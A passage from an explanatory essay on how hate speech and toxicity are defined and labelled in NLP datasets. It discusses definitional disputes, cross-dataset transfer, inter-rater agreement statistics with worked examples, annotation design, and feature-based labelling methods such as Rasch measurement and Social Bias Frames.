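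Hate speech may not require hatred. The political scientist Katharine Gelber thinks the term is misleading because it suggests intense dislike of a person for any reason. Alexander Brown and Adriana Sinclair, in *Conceptual Frontiers in the Understanding of Hate Speech*, point out that nobody can work out the term's meaning from its two words, just as nobody could with "guinea pig". Those who tie hate speech to hatred have to explain whose hatred they mean. A remark may reveal the speaker's hatred, or it may be likely to arouse hatred in an audience, and a cynical politician can arouse hatred without feeling any. Davidson and colleagues' definition allows for this, since an intention to insult a group is enough.

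People disagree more about whether dominant groups can be targets. Khurana and colleagues illustrate the question with the sentence "white men are trash". On some accounts the special harm of hate speech is that it lowers a group's position in the social hierarchy, and one could argue that a remark about white men does little to lower theirs. Brown and Sinclair, however, think that slurs against White people can be hate speech in the ordinary sense, because they can resemble the clearest cases closely enough. They also hope that an even-handed concept might slow the cycle in which each side answers hate speech with more of it. Dataset creators have taken both positions. HateXplain, a 2021 set of posts from Twitter and Gab, includes men and white people as possible targets, while the Dynamically Generated Hate Speech Dataset, from the same year, explicitly excludes them. Davidson and colleagues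 don't mention dominant groups, so their raters had to decide for themselves.

These disagreements might persist because people are talking about different things. Brown argued in 2017 that "hate speech" is "systematically ambiguous", with a family of meanings. He and Sinclair distinguish a legal concept of hate speech, tied to particular laws, from an ordinary one, which they call a thick normative concept. On their account, the instances of the ordinary concept have no single feature in common. People compare a new case with exemplars such as Holocaust denial, and it counts as hate speech if it resembles them closely enough in at least four of five respects: target, style, message, act and effect.

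A trained classifier also classifies new cases by their resemblance to earlier examples, so this account suits it better than a checklist would. But Brown and Sinclair add that the comparison must reflect the purposes a society can reasonably expect the concept to serve, and the labelled examples don't contain those purposes. They also think vagueness has advantages, since a loose term gives people who disagree a shared vocabulary for arguing. That is probably true of public debate, but two raters who use one label for different things will produce a noisy dataset.

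### The case against "toxic", and for it

Some critics reject the category of toxicity itself. Chronis (2026), in *NLP as language ideology*, argues that the industry builds it from a contrast between civil, healthy, rational speech and unhealthy, emotional speech. In her account, the industry's ideal speaker takes part in reasoned debate and uses language mainly to convey information. She finds the same preference in a dataset for "detoxifying" text, whose rewrites preserve a comment's factual content but neglect what it expresses or shows about the speaker. She thinks the category may reinforce norms of white maleness and favour users who are profitable to platforms.

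Suppose a migrant's daughter replies to the comment about council flats: "Oh piss off. My mum waited nine years." Her reply is rude by almost anyone's standard, and the man's comment isn't. A newspaper that removed toxic comments might well delete hers and keep his. Chronis's criticism seems strongest in cases like this, where the calmer person has less at stake.

Berry (2023), in *Tracing “Toxicity” Through Code*, makes a related complaint after reading the code of a Google and Jigsaw tool for comparing toxicity models. The models learnt from Wikipedia comments that raters had sorted into toxic and healthy contributions. Berry argues that the category looks more stable than it is after passing through several layers of software, and that each comment is classified simply as toxic or not.

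The word "toxic" still has some merit, because it doesn't accuse anyone of hatred and it covers insults to cyclists, whom few definitions of hate speech would protect. A newspaper can also want a civil comment section without believing that civil speech is better everywhere. Chronis's argument is stronger against a platform that hosts most of a country's public debate, or against researchers who present toxicity scores as a neutral measure of harm. Replacing "toxic" with "uncivil" or "offensive" also wouldn't help the migrant's daughter much.

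### Training on one definition and testing on another

If the definitions differ as much as they seem to, a model trained under one should do badly under another. Researchers usually report such tests as an F1 score, which combines two proportions. Precision is the share of flagged comments that really have the label, and recall is the share of comments with the label that the model flags. F1 is

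2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

and it is low if either proportion is low. In the example of the 1,000 comments, a model that copied Jigsaw's labels perfectly would have a recall of 100% against the published definition, but a precision of only 50/130, or 38%. Its F1 would be 0.56.

Perspective has matched the labels in other datasets well in one case and poorly in another. Jigsaw's team entered it in OffensEval, a 2019 contest on detecting offensive language, without extra training. It came 12th out of 103 submissions with an F1 of 0.79, so what it scored as toxic overlapped heavily with what the contest's raters labelled offensive. However, Hartmann and colleagues report that when Gervais and colleagues (2025) used Perspective to detect political incivility in tweets from members of the US Congress, its F1 was at most 0.33 at any threshold they tried.

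An F1 of 0.33 is hard to judge without knowing what share of the tweets were uncivil. If that share is p, a program that flags every tweet has perfect recall and a precision of p, so its F1 is 2p/(1 + p). If a fifth of the tweets were uncivil, flagging every tweet would also have scored 0.33.

Differences in base rates also complicate a comparison by Fortuna and colleagues, who ran Perspective on six datasets. Perspective had a higher F1 for toxicity on Davidson's tweets than on Jigsaw's own Wikipedia comments. But about 83% of Davidson's tweets are offensive or hateful, while roughly 10% of the Wikipedia comments are toxic, so flagging everything would give an F1 of 0.91 on the tweets and about 0.18 on the comments. The difference in Perspective's scores may therefore be weak evidence about how the datasets define toxicity.

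Another of their results is more reliable. Perspective also did better on Davidson's hate speech than on Hateval's, even though flagging everything would have scored higher on Hateval (0.59 against 0.41, since Fortuna and colleagues compared hate speech only with harmless tweets). A likely reason is that Davidson and colleagues found their tweets with a lexicon of hateful terms, while Hateval's definition also covers calm remarks about housing and welfare. When Fortuna and colleagues compared the vocabulary of the datasets, Davidson's hate speech was close to Hateval's but further from Waseem and Hovy's. "Toxicity" and "aggression", both meant as umbrella terms, were not close to each other.

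None of this isolates the effect of the definition, because the datasets also differ in how their creators collected comments and how common the label is. According to Nghiem and colleagues' summary, *How well do hate speech, toxicity, abusive and offensive language classification models generalize across datasets?* (Fortuna, Soler Company and Wanner, 2021) later found that transfer depends heavily on how similar the datasets are in meaning. One might therefore expect classifiers to transfer well between datasets with similar definitions.

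To test this more directly, Khurana and colleagues broke six definitions down into nine aspects, such as whether dominant groups or stereotypes count. Waseem and Hovy's definition matches that of the Dynamically Generated Hate Speech Dataset on all nine. Khurana and colleagues then trained models on each dataset and measured how much of the hate speech in the other datasets each model recognised. Across the six datasets, models didn't tend to transfer better between datasets with similar definitions.

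Models trained on the Dynamically Generated set did best everywhere, recognising 90% of Davidson's hate speech and 95% of HateXplain's, while the rest did poorly. They may have done so well partly because 54% of the comments in this set are hateful and the figures measure only recall, so a model that flags many comments scores well. When Khurana and colleagues made the training data less balanced, the advantage shrank considerably. Transfer between existing datasets is therefore weak evidence about shapelessness, since a model can fail because the definition, the comments or the proportion that are hateful has changed.

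The same researchers also checked whether models followed the definitions of their own training data. They used HateCheck, a set of 2,968 short and fairly obvious test cases, and added cases about men and white people. They expected at least 80% accuracy on every aspect a definition mentioned, but most models fell short on several. The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus, for example, counts dominant groups as possible targets, but models trained on it missed hate speech against men. Raters had labelled 408 of the 528 training comments that mention men as not hateful, and had labelled nearly identical comments calling men trash inconsistently.

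The Dynamically Generated set had the opposite problem. Its definition excludes attacks on white people, but models trained on it flagged them anyway. Khurana and colleagues searched the training data for the word "white" and found 746 comments labelled hateful and 394 not hateful. Many of these comments claimed white superiority, so the models probably learnt to associate the word with hatred, whether white people were expressing it or were its targets.

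## How far raters agree, and what instructions change

A model can hardly learn a definition that raters apply inconsistently, as they did with the comments calling men trash. Dataset creators therefore usually have several people label the same comments, then report how far those people agree.

### Agreement beyond chance

The plain percentage of matching labels can mislead. If two raters each call one comment in twenty toxic, choosing at random, they will still agree about 90% of the time, because most comments get "not toxic" from both. An agreement coefficient corrects for the agreement that luck alone would produce. Krippendorff's alpha, one of the most common, is

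α = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement).

The observed disagreement is the share of pairs of labels on the same comment that differ. The expected disagreement is the share that would differ after randomly shuffling all the labels among the comments. Alpha is 1 if the raters never disagree, 0 if they agree no more than the shuffled labels would, and negative if they agree less.

Suppose three of the newspaper's raters label five comments:

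| Comment | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C | Pairs that differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Cyclists are parasites…" | toxic | toxic | not toxic | 2 of 3 |
| "Migrants get the council flats…" | toxic | not toxic | not toxic | 2 of 3 |
| "Oh piss off. My mum waited nine years." | toxic | toxic | toxic | 0 of 3 |
| "This bloody cycle lane is bloody brilliant" | not toxic | not toxic | not toxic | 0 of 3 |
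| "When does the new library open?" | not toxic | not toxic | not toxic | 0 of 3 |

Four of the 15 pairs differ, so the observed disagreement is 4/15, or 0.267. Six of the 15 labels are "toxic" and nine are "not toxic". If one draws a label at random and then another from the remaining 14, the chance that they differ is

2 × (6/15) × (9/14) = 0.514.

Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.267/0.514 = 0.48, although the raters agreed on 73% of the pairs. Cohen's kappa (for two raters) and Fleiss' kappa (for more) also correct for chance agreement but estimate it slightly differently. Fleiss' kappa for this table is 0.44.

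Researchers disagree on what counts as a good agreement score. *The Punjabi Geet Toxicity Dataset (PGT-FG)* (2026), which covers Punjabi songs, follows a common verbal scale on which 0.25 is "fair", 0.57 is "moderate" and 0.65 is "substantial". *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations* (Ross, Rist and colleagues, 2017) reports that Krippendorff recommended at least 0.80, or 0.66 where some uncertainty does no harm. A "substantial" score of 0.65 therefore falls just below the lower of his two limits.

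Alpha is harder to interpret when a category is rare. If two raters give the same label to 96 of 100 comments, alpha is 0.92 when they agree on 48 toxic comments and 48 harmless ones, but 0.32 when they agree on one toxic comment and 95 harmless ones. For a rare category, alpha is close to the chance that a second rater labels a comment toxic when the first one has. In the second case, the raters used the toxic label six times in total, and only two of those labels matched, both on the same comment.

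Harmless comments can also push alpha up. If the newspaper added 95 questions about library opening times to the table, and everybody marked them harmless, alpha would rise from 0.48 to 0.66. The raters would be no better at judging insults, but toxic labels would be scarce, so two raters would be unlikely to agree on one by chance. Coefficients from two datasets are therefore hard to compare unless the people who built them chose comments in similar ways.

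### Agreement in published datasets

For *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) had at least ten people label each of about 116,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. They asked whether a comment contained a personal attack or harassment, which sounds easier to settle than whether it is toxic. They tested several wordings of the question on 1,000 comments and kept the one that produced the most agreement. Raters had to pass a test, and were removed if their accuracy on hidden test questions fell below 70%. Even with these measures, agreement was low, with an alpha of 0.45.

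Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, report an agreement score of 92% for their tweets, which the crowdsourcing company CrowdFlower calculated. They give no coefficient, and agreement looks lower in their other figures. A majority of raters labeled about 5% of the tweets hate speech, but raters were unanimous on only about a quarter of those (1.3% of all tweets). A majority labeled 76% of the tweets offensive language, and raters were unanimous on about seven in ten of those (53% of all tweets). Most tweets had exactly three raters, according to *HateCheck* (2020). If all of them did, two raters picked at random would have agreed on about 77% of the tweets, which implies a coefficient of roughly 0.45 to 0.5.

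The table compares these figures with others. The HateXplain figure comes from *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026). The newer datasets come from *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), on anti-immigrant hate on TikTok; *MexHat* (2026), on Mexican Spanish videos; and *Overcoming Low-Resource Barriers in Tulu* (2025), on comments in Tulu, a language of southern India.

| Dataset | Categories | Agreement |
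|---|---|---|
| Ross and colleagues | Hate speech or not (members of the public) | Alpha between 0.18 and 0.29 |
| Wulczyn and colleagues | Personal attack or not | Alpha 0.45 |
| Davidson and colleagues | Hateful, offensive, neither | No coefficient; roughly 0.45 to 0.5 by the estimate above |
| HateXplain | Hateful, offensive, normal | Alpha 0.42 |
| *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* | Anti-immigrant or not | Alpha 0.43 |
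| *MexHat* | Hateful, offensive, neither | Kappa 0.42 |
| *The Punjabi Geet Toxicity Dataset (PGT-FG)* | Toxicity | Kappa 0.65 |
| *Overcoming Low-Resource Barriers in Tulu* | Offensive language | Alpha 0.98 |

Most of the values lie between 0.4 and 0.5, and the 2026 figures are not clearly better than the older ones. The Tulu result is far above the rest, and it would be useful to know how the raters achieved it, especially since its creators also mention sarcasm and allusions that made comments hard to judge. Some of the spread probably comes from how the tasks were designed. HateBRXplain, a set of comments about Brazilian politicians, reached 0.75, but its raters were two experts who chose between only two categories.

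### Showing raters a definition

Ross and colleagues tested whether a definition helps raters agree, using German tweets from early 2016, when many refugees were arriving in Europe. Six of the researchers first labelled 541 tweets themselves, two people to a tweet. Although they knew the published definitions, their alpha was 0.38. They mention "the refugees will live off our money" as a remark that is hard to classify, and it closely resembles the comment about council flats.

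Fifty-six participants judged 20 tweets each, saying whether each tweet was hate speech, whether Twitter should ban it, and how offensive it was on a scale from 1 to 6. Twenty-five of them, assigned at random, saw Twitter's definition of hateful conduct at the start of the survey and again above every tweet. The other 31 saw no definition and gave their own opinion.

Participants who saw Twitter's definition of hate speech would have banned 32.6% of the tweets, against 17.6% for those who didn't. They called fewer tweets hate speech (32.6% against 40.3%), but with so few participants that difference could easily be chance. In all but 18 of 500 cases, they gave the same answer to whether a tweet was hate speech and whether it should be banned. Ross and colleagues conclude that these participants adjusted their opinions to match the definition. But they may only have noticed that the definition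 was a list of things users may not post.

Agreement didn't consistently improve, and alpha stayed between 0.18 and 0.29 across the two groups and three questions. As groups, however, the participants saw the tweets in much the same way. The share of people who called a tweet hate speech in one group correlated with the share in the other at 0.90. Averaging can explain this. By a standard formula from psychological testing, if single raters have a reliability of r, the average of k raters has a reliability of

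kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

With r = 0.25 and 28 raters, this comes to 0.90. A group of raters can therefore rank tweets consistently even when one rater's label poorly predicts another's. Ross and colleagues suggest that researchers might predict how hateful a tweet is instead of classifying it as hateful or not.

### Asking for an opinion or for a rule

Raters may need far more guidance than Twitter's two-sentence definition. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) argues that dataset creators should first choose between two kinds of annotation. In opinion-based annotation, raters give their own view, as in a survey, and disagreement is part of the result. In prescriptive annotation, they set their own view aside and apply a given rule, so disagreement means that somebody misapplied the rule or that the rule has a gap. Many datasets,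 including Waseem and Hovy's with its criterion about "problematic" hashtags, do neither, so their labels don't record a range of opinion or reflect a single standard.

To show the difference, Röttger and colleagues recruited 60 crowdworkers in Britain and randomly divided them into three groups of 20. Everyone labelled the same 200 tweets from Davidson's data as hateful or not. The tweets were difficult, since the original raters had split two to one on each.

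| Group | Question | Guidance | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion-based | Do you personally feel this is hateful? | Ignore what other people might think | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | Does this meet the criteria for hate speech? | Detailed guidelines; ignore your own feelings | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control | Does this meet the criteria for hate speech? | One sentence: abusive, and aimed at a protected group or its members | 72.5% | 0.15 |

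The short definition worked no better than no definition, much as in the experiment with the refugee tweets. The control group also tended to disagree about the same posts as the opinion group, so its members were probably relying on their own views. The word "abusive" gave them little other guidance, since it is itself a thick word.

The detailed guidelines may not fully explain the 0.78. Judging by the published prompts, only the prescriptive group was told to disregard its feelings, and the control group had neither that instruction nor the guidelines. *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (2026) also cites other studies in which guidelines helped less. In work by Parmar and colleagues, guidelines with different amounts of detail produced different labels, but more detail didn't necessarily help. In two studies of media bias, raters had clear guidelines but agreement stayed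 low.

### The layout of the task

The arrangement of the questions on the screen affects the labels even when the definition stays the same. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 American raters to five layouts. Everyone read the same definitions and examples, and the researchers collected three sets of labels for the same 3,000 tweets under each layout.

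| Layout | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

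Raters who judged all their tweets for hate speech first gave that label a quarter more often than raters who saw both options on one screen. The single screen produced the fewest labels of both kinds. Survey researchers have long known that people tend to settle for a good-enough answer, and leaving a box unticked takes no effort. Kern and colleagues suspect the single screen is also the most common layout in practice, because it takes the fewest clicks.

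Kern and colleagues compared the majority labels tweet by tweet and found an alpha of only 0.48 to 0.60 between any two layouts for hate speech. Layout can't explain all of this disagreement, because each majority label came from only three people, and two groups using identical screens would also have disagreed about many tweets.

The researchers then trained a separate model on the labels from each layout. On tweets the models hadn't seen, alpha between their predictions ranged from 0.75 to 0.84 for hate speech and from 0.68 to 0.90 for offensive language. For offensive language, the model trained on single-screen labels differed most from the others. The effect on accuracy was smaller. Balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on tweets with the label and on tweets without it) ranged from 0.77 to 0.80 for offensive language and from 0.68 to 0.70 for hate speech. Models also did no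 better on labels from their own layout than on labels from the others. So the choice of layout wouldn't ruin a newspaper's classifier, but it might noticeably change how many comments the classifier flags, for reasons unrelated to the newspaper's policy.

### Why raters disagree

Low agreement can come from mistakes or ambiguous comments as well as from a clash of values. One of the newspaper's raters may click the wrong button. "Nice one, Dave" may be praise or sarcasm. "Get them out" may refer to migrants or to a football team's owners, depending on the article above it. The raters may also all understand the remark about cyclists but differ over whether it is acceptable.

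Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues (2023), in *Why Don't You Do It Right?*, tried to measure how common each cause is. They took 2,574 tweets that had divided five crowdworkers, from a dataset about covid, American elections and Black Lives Matter described in *Agreeing to Disagree* (2021). A trained linguist then assigned each tweet a main cause of disagreement:

| Main cause | Tweets | Share |
|---|---|---|
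| Raters' subjectivity | 1,699 | 66% |
| Ambiguous text | 503 | 20% |
| Missing information | 360 | 14% |
| Careless labelling | 12 | 0.5% |

These shares are uncertain. The linguist had to infer the causes from the tweets, and tended to suspect personal bias when the topic was divisive. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) similarly argues that this method treats the rater's identity as a property of the text. A second linguist labelled 200 of the tweets and agreed only moderately with the first (kappa 0.59). About 40% of the tweets had more than one cause. Careless labels were rare partly because the dataset's creators had already screened out careless workers.

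"Subjectivity" also covers two different kinds of disagreement. Some tweets attacked a political movement, and raters may have judged them by their own politics. Others, such as a complaint about a second wave of covid, merely contained a swear word, and people differ in how much swearing bothers them. Only the first kind is a clear case of the contestedness Gallie had in mind.

The raters for *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset about how toxic comments work in context, classified their own disagreements. They had chosen identical answers for 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and set aside answers that were different but equally right, agreement was at least 72% for every question. Most of the remaining disagreements were subjective and usually came from reading the comment differently, though the raters accepted each other's readings as valid.

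*Consistency is Key* (2023) recommends asking the same person to label an item twice, which would help to separate slips from settled views. A rater who changes her label after a month was probably unsure or careless, while one who repeats it probably meant it. Hardly anyone runs this check; *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) cites a count in which 56 of more than 80,000 papers on language processing reported one. It also cites evidence that managers often treat every low-agreement label as a mistake and refuse to pay the raters, which does not fix an unclear instruction.

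Another check is to compare agreement on hate speech with agreement on less contested categories. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), raters sorted tweets into hateful, offensive and neutral with a kappa of 0.50. The average kappa was 0.71 for adult content but only 0.25 for scams. People rarely disagree about scams because they approve of fraud, so a low coefficient is weak evidence that people's values conflict. Comparisons with sentiment (whether a text is positive or negative) are mixed. *SEAHateCheck* (2026), which covers Southeast Asian languages, reports less agreement on hate speech than on sentiment, while the raters of the Punjabi songs reached 0.65 on toxicity and only 0.25 on sentiment.

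### What a strict rule settles

The newspaper could get its raters to agree more often by adopting a rule that insults count as toxic only when they target a group protected by discrimination law. Everyone would then mark the remark about cyclists "not toxic". But if the raters had split because they disagreed about whether people may call cyclists parasites, the rule wouldn't change their minds. The editors would have answered that question before the labelling began. The labels would be more reliable, but it would be no clearer whether they captured toxicity.

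Raters who agree can still share a mistake, and trying to increase agreement can make a measurement worse. Harvey and colleagues interviewed a researcher who had labelled gender stereotypes in trial transcripts. Her team chose to label longer stretches of text because this would increase agreement, so a stereotype that came up three times in an exchange counted only once. She pointed out that repetition makes a stereotype affect listeners more. Wulczyn and colleagues took a similar risk when they chose the wording that raters agreed on most, since a different wording might have been closer to what they wanted to measure.

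The same objection limits what we can conclude about thick concepts from the 0.78. It is good evidence that twenty people can apply a detailed rule in nearly the same way, whatever they think of it. Hare could take this to show that description is enough. Elstein and Hurka could answer that whoever wrote the guidelines had already supplied the values. Neither reading is compelling unless the posts that fit the guidelines are also the hateful ones. The raters had been told to disregard their own feelings about whether a post was hateful, so their agreement doesn't establish this.

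A platform can reply that it doesn't need to know which posts are really hateful. Röttger and colleagues point out that social media companies moderate according to their own policies, so they need labels that apply those policies. Consistency also matters to the people who post. Without a rule, what happens to the remark about cyclists depends on which three raters see it. People can also read and challenge a written rule, which they can't do with the private standards behind a majority vote.

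This seems a good reply as long as the platform claims only that a comment broke its rule. It is weaker when somebody publishes the labels as a dataset of "hate speech", or uses a model trained on them to measure how toxic a country's politics has become, because readers of that research will take the words in their ordinary sense. The platform also has to check that raters apply the rule as intended, which a high kappa can't establish. And no rule covers every case. Facebook's guidelines for moderators ran to 300 pages, according to a leak in 2021, and Röttger and colleagues accept that raters will always have to use their own judgement on some comments the guidelines don't cover.

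## Labelling the features of a comment separately from the verdict

However long the rule is, raters still have to decide whether a comment breaks it. A newspaper could instead ask them only to label the features a comment contains, and its editors would write a rule that turns those labels into a verdict. If Hare was right that description alone determines what a thick word applies to, these verdicts should match the ones raters would give directly.

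### How the procedure works

Suppose the newspaper's raters answer four questions about each comment:

| Question | "Cyclists are parasites…" | "Migrants get the council flats…" | "Oh piss off. My mum waited nine years." |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the writer mention a group defined by where its members come from? | no | yes | no |
| Does the writer liken anyone to an animal, a parasite or a disease? | yes | no | no |
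| Does the writer claim that a group gets public housing or money? | no | yes | no |
| Does the comment contain a word from the list of swear words? | no | no | yes |

Raters can answer all four questions without approving or disapproving of anything. The editors might then flag every comment that gets a yes to the second or fourth question, which would catch the remark about cyclists and the daughter's reply. Or, roughly in the spirit of Hateval's definition, they might flag comments that get a yes to both the first and the third, which would catch only the complaint about council flats. The two rules give opposite verdicts on all three comments, although the labels are the same. The editors' values influence the verdicts through the choice of both rule and questions, since a feature nobody asked about can't affect the result.

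Calculating verdicts from labelled features would let the editors change their policy without paying anyone to relabel the comments, and a reader who objected to a deletion could find out which feature caused it. But the method works only if the calculated verdicts match the verdicts people would give if the newspaper asked them directly.

### Asking about facts and asking about violations

Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, compared asking people to label features with asking them for a verdict. They invented four codes of conduct, each with three forbidden features, and collected 2,000 images or comments for each code. They avoided features that depend on somebody's intentions, and kept "sexually provocative" out of the dress code.

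| Setting | Features that break the code | Extra violations when calculated from features |
|---|---|---|
| Clothes at an office or school | High skin exposure; text or pictures; short shorts or a short skirt | Under 8 percentage points |
| School meals | High sugar content; a significant amount of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables | 15 to 20 points |
| Dogs in an apartment building | Large; not well groomed; appears aggressive | 15 to 20 points |
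| Comments on a forum | Negative remarks about race, religion or another sensitive characteristic; threats; obscene language | Under 8 points |

The raters were crowdworkers in the United States and Canada, with twenty per item in each group. The feature group said whether each of the three features was present, without seeing the code. If a rater said yes to any of them, the researchers counted a violation. The rule group read the code, said whether the item violated it, and then said which features justified the answer. The rule group's task looks much like prescriptive annotation, although Balagopalan and colleagues class prescriptive raters with their feature group, arguing that both assess facts.

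In all four settings, the feature group's answers produced more violations than the rule group's, although the two methods should agree because an item breaks a code exactly when it has one of the features. The rule group was also less likely to report 11 of the 12 features. The two groups' verdicts differed significantly on 37.8% of the meals but on only 3.5% of the comments. A test at the usual 5% level can flag 3.5% of items by chance, so the evidence of a gap for comments comes from the average over all 2,000.

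The researchers then trained classifiers on each group's labels and tested them on new items, treating the rule group's verdicts as correct. Models trained on feature labels were less accurate and raised more false alarms. Using feature labels reduced accuracy about as much as adding errors to 20% to 40% of the training labels, or discarding at least half of the training data. For comments, switching from feature labels to the rule group's labels raised a small model's accuracy by 5.5%, while switching to a larger model raised it by 2.1%. But results for comments varied a good deal between training runs, and the gap wasn't always statistically significant.

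The test clearly favoured models trained on the rule group's labels. Balagopalan and colleagues defend the test on the grounds that such systems are meant to automate the judgements people would reach. That is reasonable if the newspaper wants to imitate its moderators, but the feature group may have been right about the dogs if the newspaper wants to apply its code as written.

### Why the two groups differed

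The feature group may have lacked context, since an outfit that shows a lot of skin for an office may be unremarkable at a party. The researchers therefore asked a third group the same feature questions but told them the purpose, such as finding dogs that "would not be out of place in small indoor spaces". On average, this group's labels still differed from the rule group's, and for meals and dogs they didn't differ significantly from the original feature group's.

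The way of combining the answers may also matter. If a rater wrongly says yes to each feature one time in ten, independently, the calculation produces a false violation in

1 − 0.9³ = 27%

of harmless items. Someone who answers a single question about the rule might make that mistake only one time in ten. But this probably isn't the whole explanation. With a subsample of items, the researchers had people who knew the rule consider the features before giving a verdict, and found no significant difference from asking for the verdict first.

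A more likely explanation is that neither feature group knew that a yes would count against anyone. The third group was told a purpose but never saw the rule. A rater who wrongly calls a spaniel large has only misdescribed the dog, but one who wrongly says it breaks the code could make its owner lose their home. Balagopalan and colleagues similarly suggest that people gave the benefit of the doubt in close cases because a wrong accusation does harm.

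If this is right, the gap reflects caution about accusing people and reveals little about thick words. The differences between settings also support this reading, though there were only four. The gap was widest for meals and dogs, where features such as fried food are mostly neutral. It was narrower for comments, although "obscene" and "threatening" are much more evaluative than those features.

The gap is evidence against the view that collecting features and applying a rule gives the same verdicts as asking people to judge, but it doesn't refute separability. The codes define a violation by its features, so a description that covered the right cases existed from the start, and people applied it differently when they knew the rule. An analysis like Elstein and Hurka's can accommodate this, because "high" and "large" don't set an exact standard. Deciding how much skin is too much for an office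 is an evaluation, and it helps to fix what the description covers.

If the newspaper responded by showing the rule to the people who record features, their answers might depend on the rule and its penalty. Labels collected when the penalty was a polite warning might then not suit a policy of deleting comments. The newspaper would lose much of the benefit of keeping features and verdicts apart.

### Ten questions and one scale

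In *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning*, Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020) set out to measure how hateful a comment is, on a scale from supportive remarks about a group to calls for genocide. For their Measuring Hate Speech project, 11,143 American crowdworkers each read 26 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit and answered up to ten questions about each one. If a rater found no identity group in a comment, the survey skipped most of the questions. It would have skipped them for the remark about cyclists, because its list of identity groups covered race, religion, gender and similar categories.

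In the table, a question's difficulty indicates how hateful a comment has to be before raters tend to choose the more hateful answers. The last column gives one interpretation of how neutral each question is.

| Question | Difficulty | What the rater has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | −2.62 | How positive or negative the comment is |
| Respect | −2.26 | A thick concept |
| Attacking or defending the group | −1.10 | Mostly the writer's stance |
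| Insulting | −0.94 | A thick concept |
| Status | −0.51 | Whether the writer calls the group inferior |
| Dehumanizing | 0.61 | A thick concept, with comparison to an animal as an example |
| Humiliating | 0.63 | A thick concept |
| Hate speech | 0.86 | The verdict itself |
| Violence | 2.22 | Whether the writer calls for violence |
| Genocide | 3.11 | Whether the writer calls for mass killing |

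The questions about status, violence and genocide are fairly neutral, since a rater can report that a writer calls a group inferior without taking a view on it. But rating a comment as "insulting" or "humiliating" requires the same sort of judgement as rating it "hateful".

To combine the answers, the researchers used a many-facet Rasch model, a statistical model of a kind used in educational testing, where examiners differ in strictness. It assumes that

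ln(P_k / P_(k−1)) = comment's hatefulness − item's difficulty − rater's severity − step threshold.

Here P_k is the probability that a rater chooses answer k, and P_(k−1) is the probability of the next milder answer. The step threshold lets some steps between answers, such as from "agree" to "strongly agree", be harder than others.

"Severity" is confusing here because a severe rater seldom finds comments hateful, as Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022) explain in *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus*. Such a rater gives low marks for hatefulness, just as a severe examiner gives low marks.

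One of the project's example comments, which calls people human cockroaches, scored 1.51. Suppose that raters can only say yes or no to whether it is dehumanizing, with a step threshold of 0. For a lenient rater with a severity of −1, the right-hand side is

1.51 − 0.61 − (−1) = 1.90,

which gives a probability of yes of 1/(1 + e^(−1.90)), or 87%. For a severe rater with a severity of +1, it is

1.51 − 0.61 − 1 = −0.10,

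which gives 48%. These two people will often give different answers even if they would rank comments in the same order.

The model estimates all the quantities on the right from the raters' answers. A yes from the severe rater is then evidence of a more hateful comment than a yes from the lenient one. To tell a severe rater from someone who happened to get mild comments, the researchers gave everyone six comments from a shared set and had about four people rate each of the other comments. Kennedy and colleagues therefore say that low agreement between raters is not a problem in itself, as long as each rater is consistent. The scores had a reliability of 0.94, but they barely separated hostile comments from dehumanizing ones.

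The model gives each rater only one severity, which works if raters share a scale and differ only in where they draw the line, as people differ over where "tall" begins. It doesn't suit a rater who is quick to see contempt for Muslims and slow to see contempt for Christians, or one who ranks comments in a different order because of her politics. Contested concepts produce disagreements of this second kind. Kennedy and colleagues point out that standard tests can detect questions that work differently for some kinds of comment. They also removed raters whose answers fitted the model badly. This and other checks excluded 31.6% of all raters. Most of those excluded were probably careless, but some may have had unusual values and applied them consistently.

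Breaking the verdict into components didn't make the raters agree more. Sachdeva and colleagues found an alpha below 0.5 for each of the ten questions, and the verdict on hate speech had the highest. Part of the difference may come from the number of possible answers, since most component questions offered five and the verdict only three, and merging answers raised agreement. Raters agreed better about which kind of group a comment targeted, which was one of the most neutral questions they were asked. Alpha was above 0.60 for every category except age.

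### Social Bias Frames

Sap, Gabriel and colleagues (2019), in *Social Bias Frames*, tried to record what a post implies. Their example is "we shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women", from which most listeners would infer that women are less qualified. Three crowdworkers read each of 44,671 posts and said whether it could offend anyone, whether its writer meant to offend, and whether it contained lewd or sexual content. If they thought a post targeted a group, they named the group and wrote out the stereotype.

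An implied stereotype seems a promising feature label. A rater can write "women are less qualified" without deciding whether implying it is wrong. In this project, however, raters reached the questions about groups only if they had already found the post at least potentially offensive. Someone who saw nothing offensive in the complaint about council flats would have left no record that it concerned migrants. Because the verdict determined which features raters recorded, it is hard to tell from the labels whether those features determine the verdict.

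Raters agreed more on lewdness (alpha 0.62) than on offensiveness (0.51) or intent to offend (0.46). The lewdness question covered "lewd or sexual" content, so raters could answer it by noticing a reference to sex, whatever they thought of it. They could do this even if they rejected the values in the word "lewd", which was the philosophers' example of a word whose values one can reject.

The researchers also trained two early language models, GPT and GPT-2, to fill in the answers. The models recognised offensive posts with an F1 score of about 0.8 but were poor at writing out what the posts implied.

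### Classifying through adjectives

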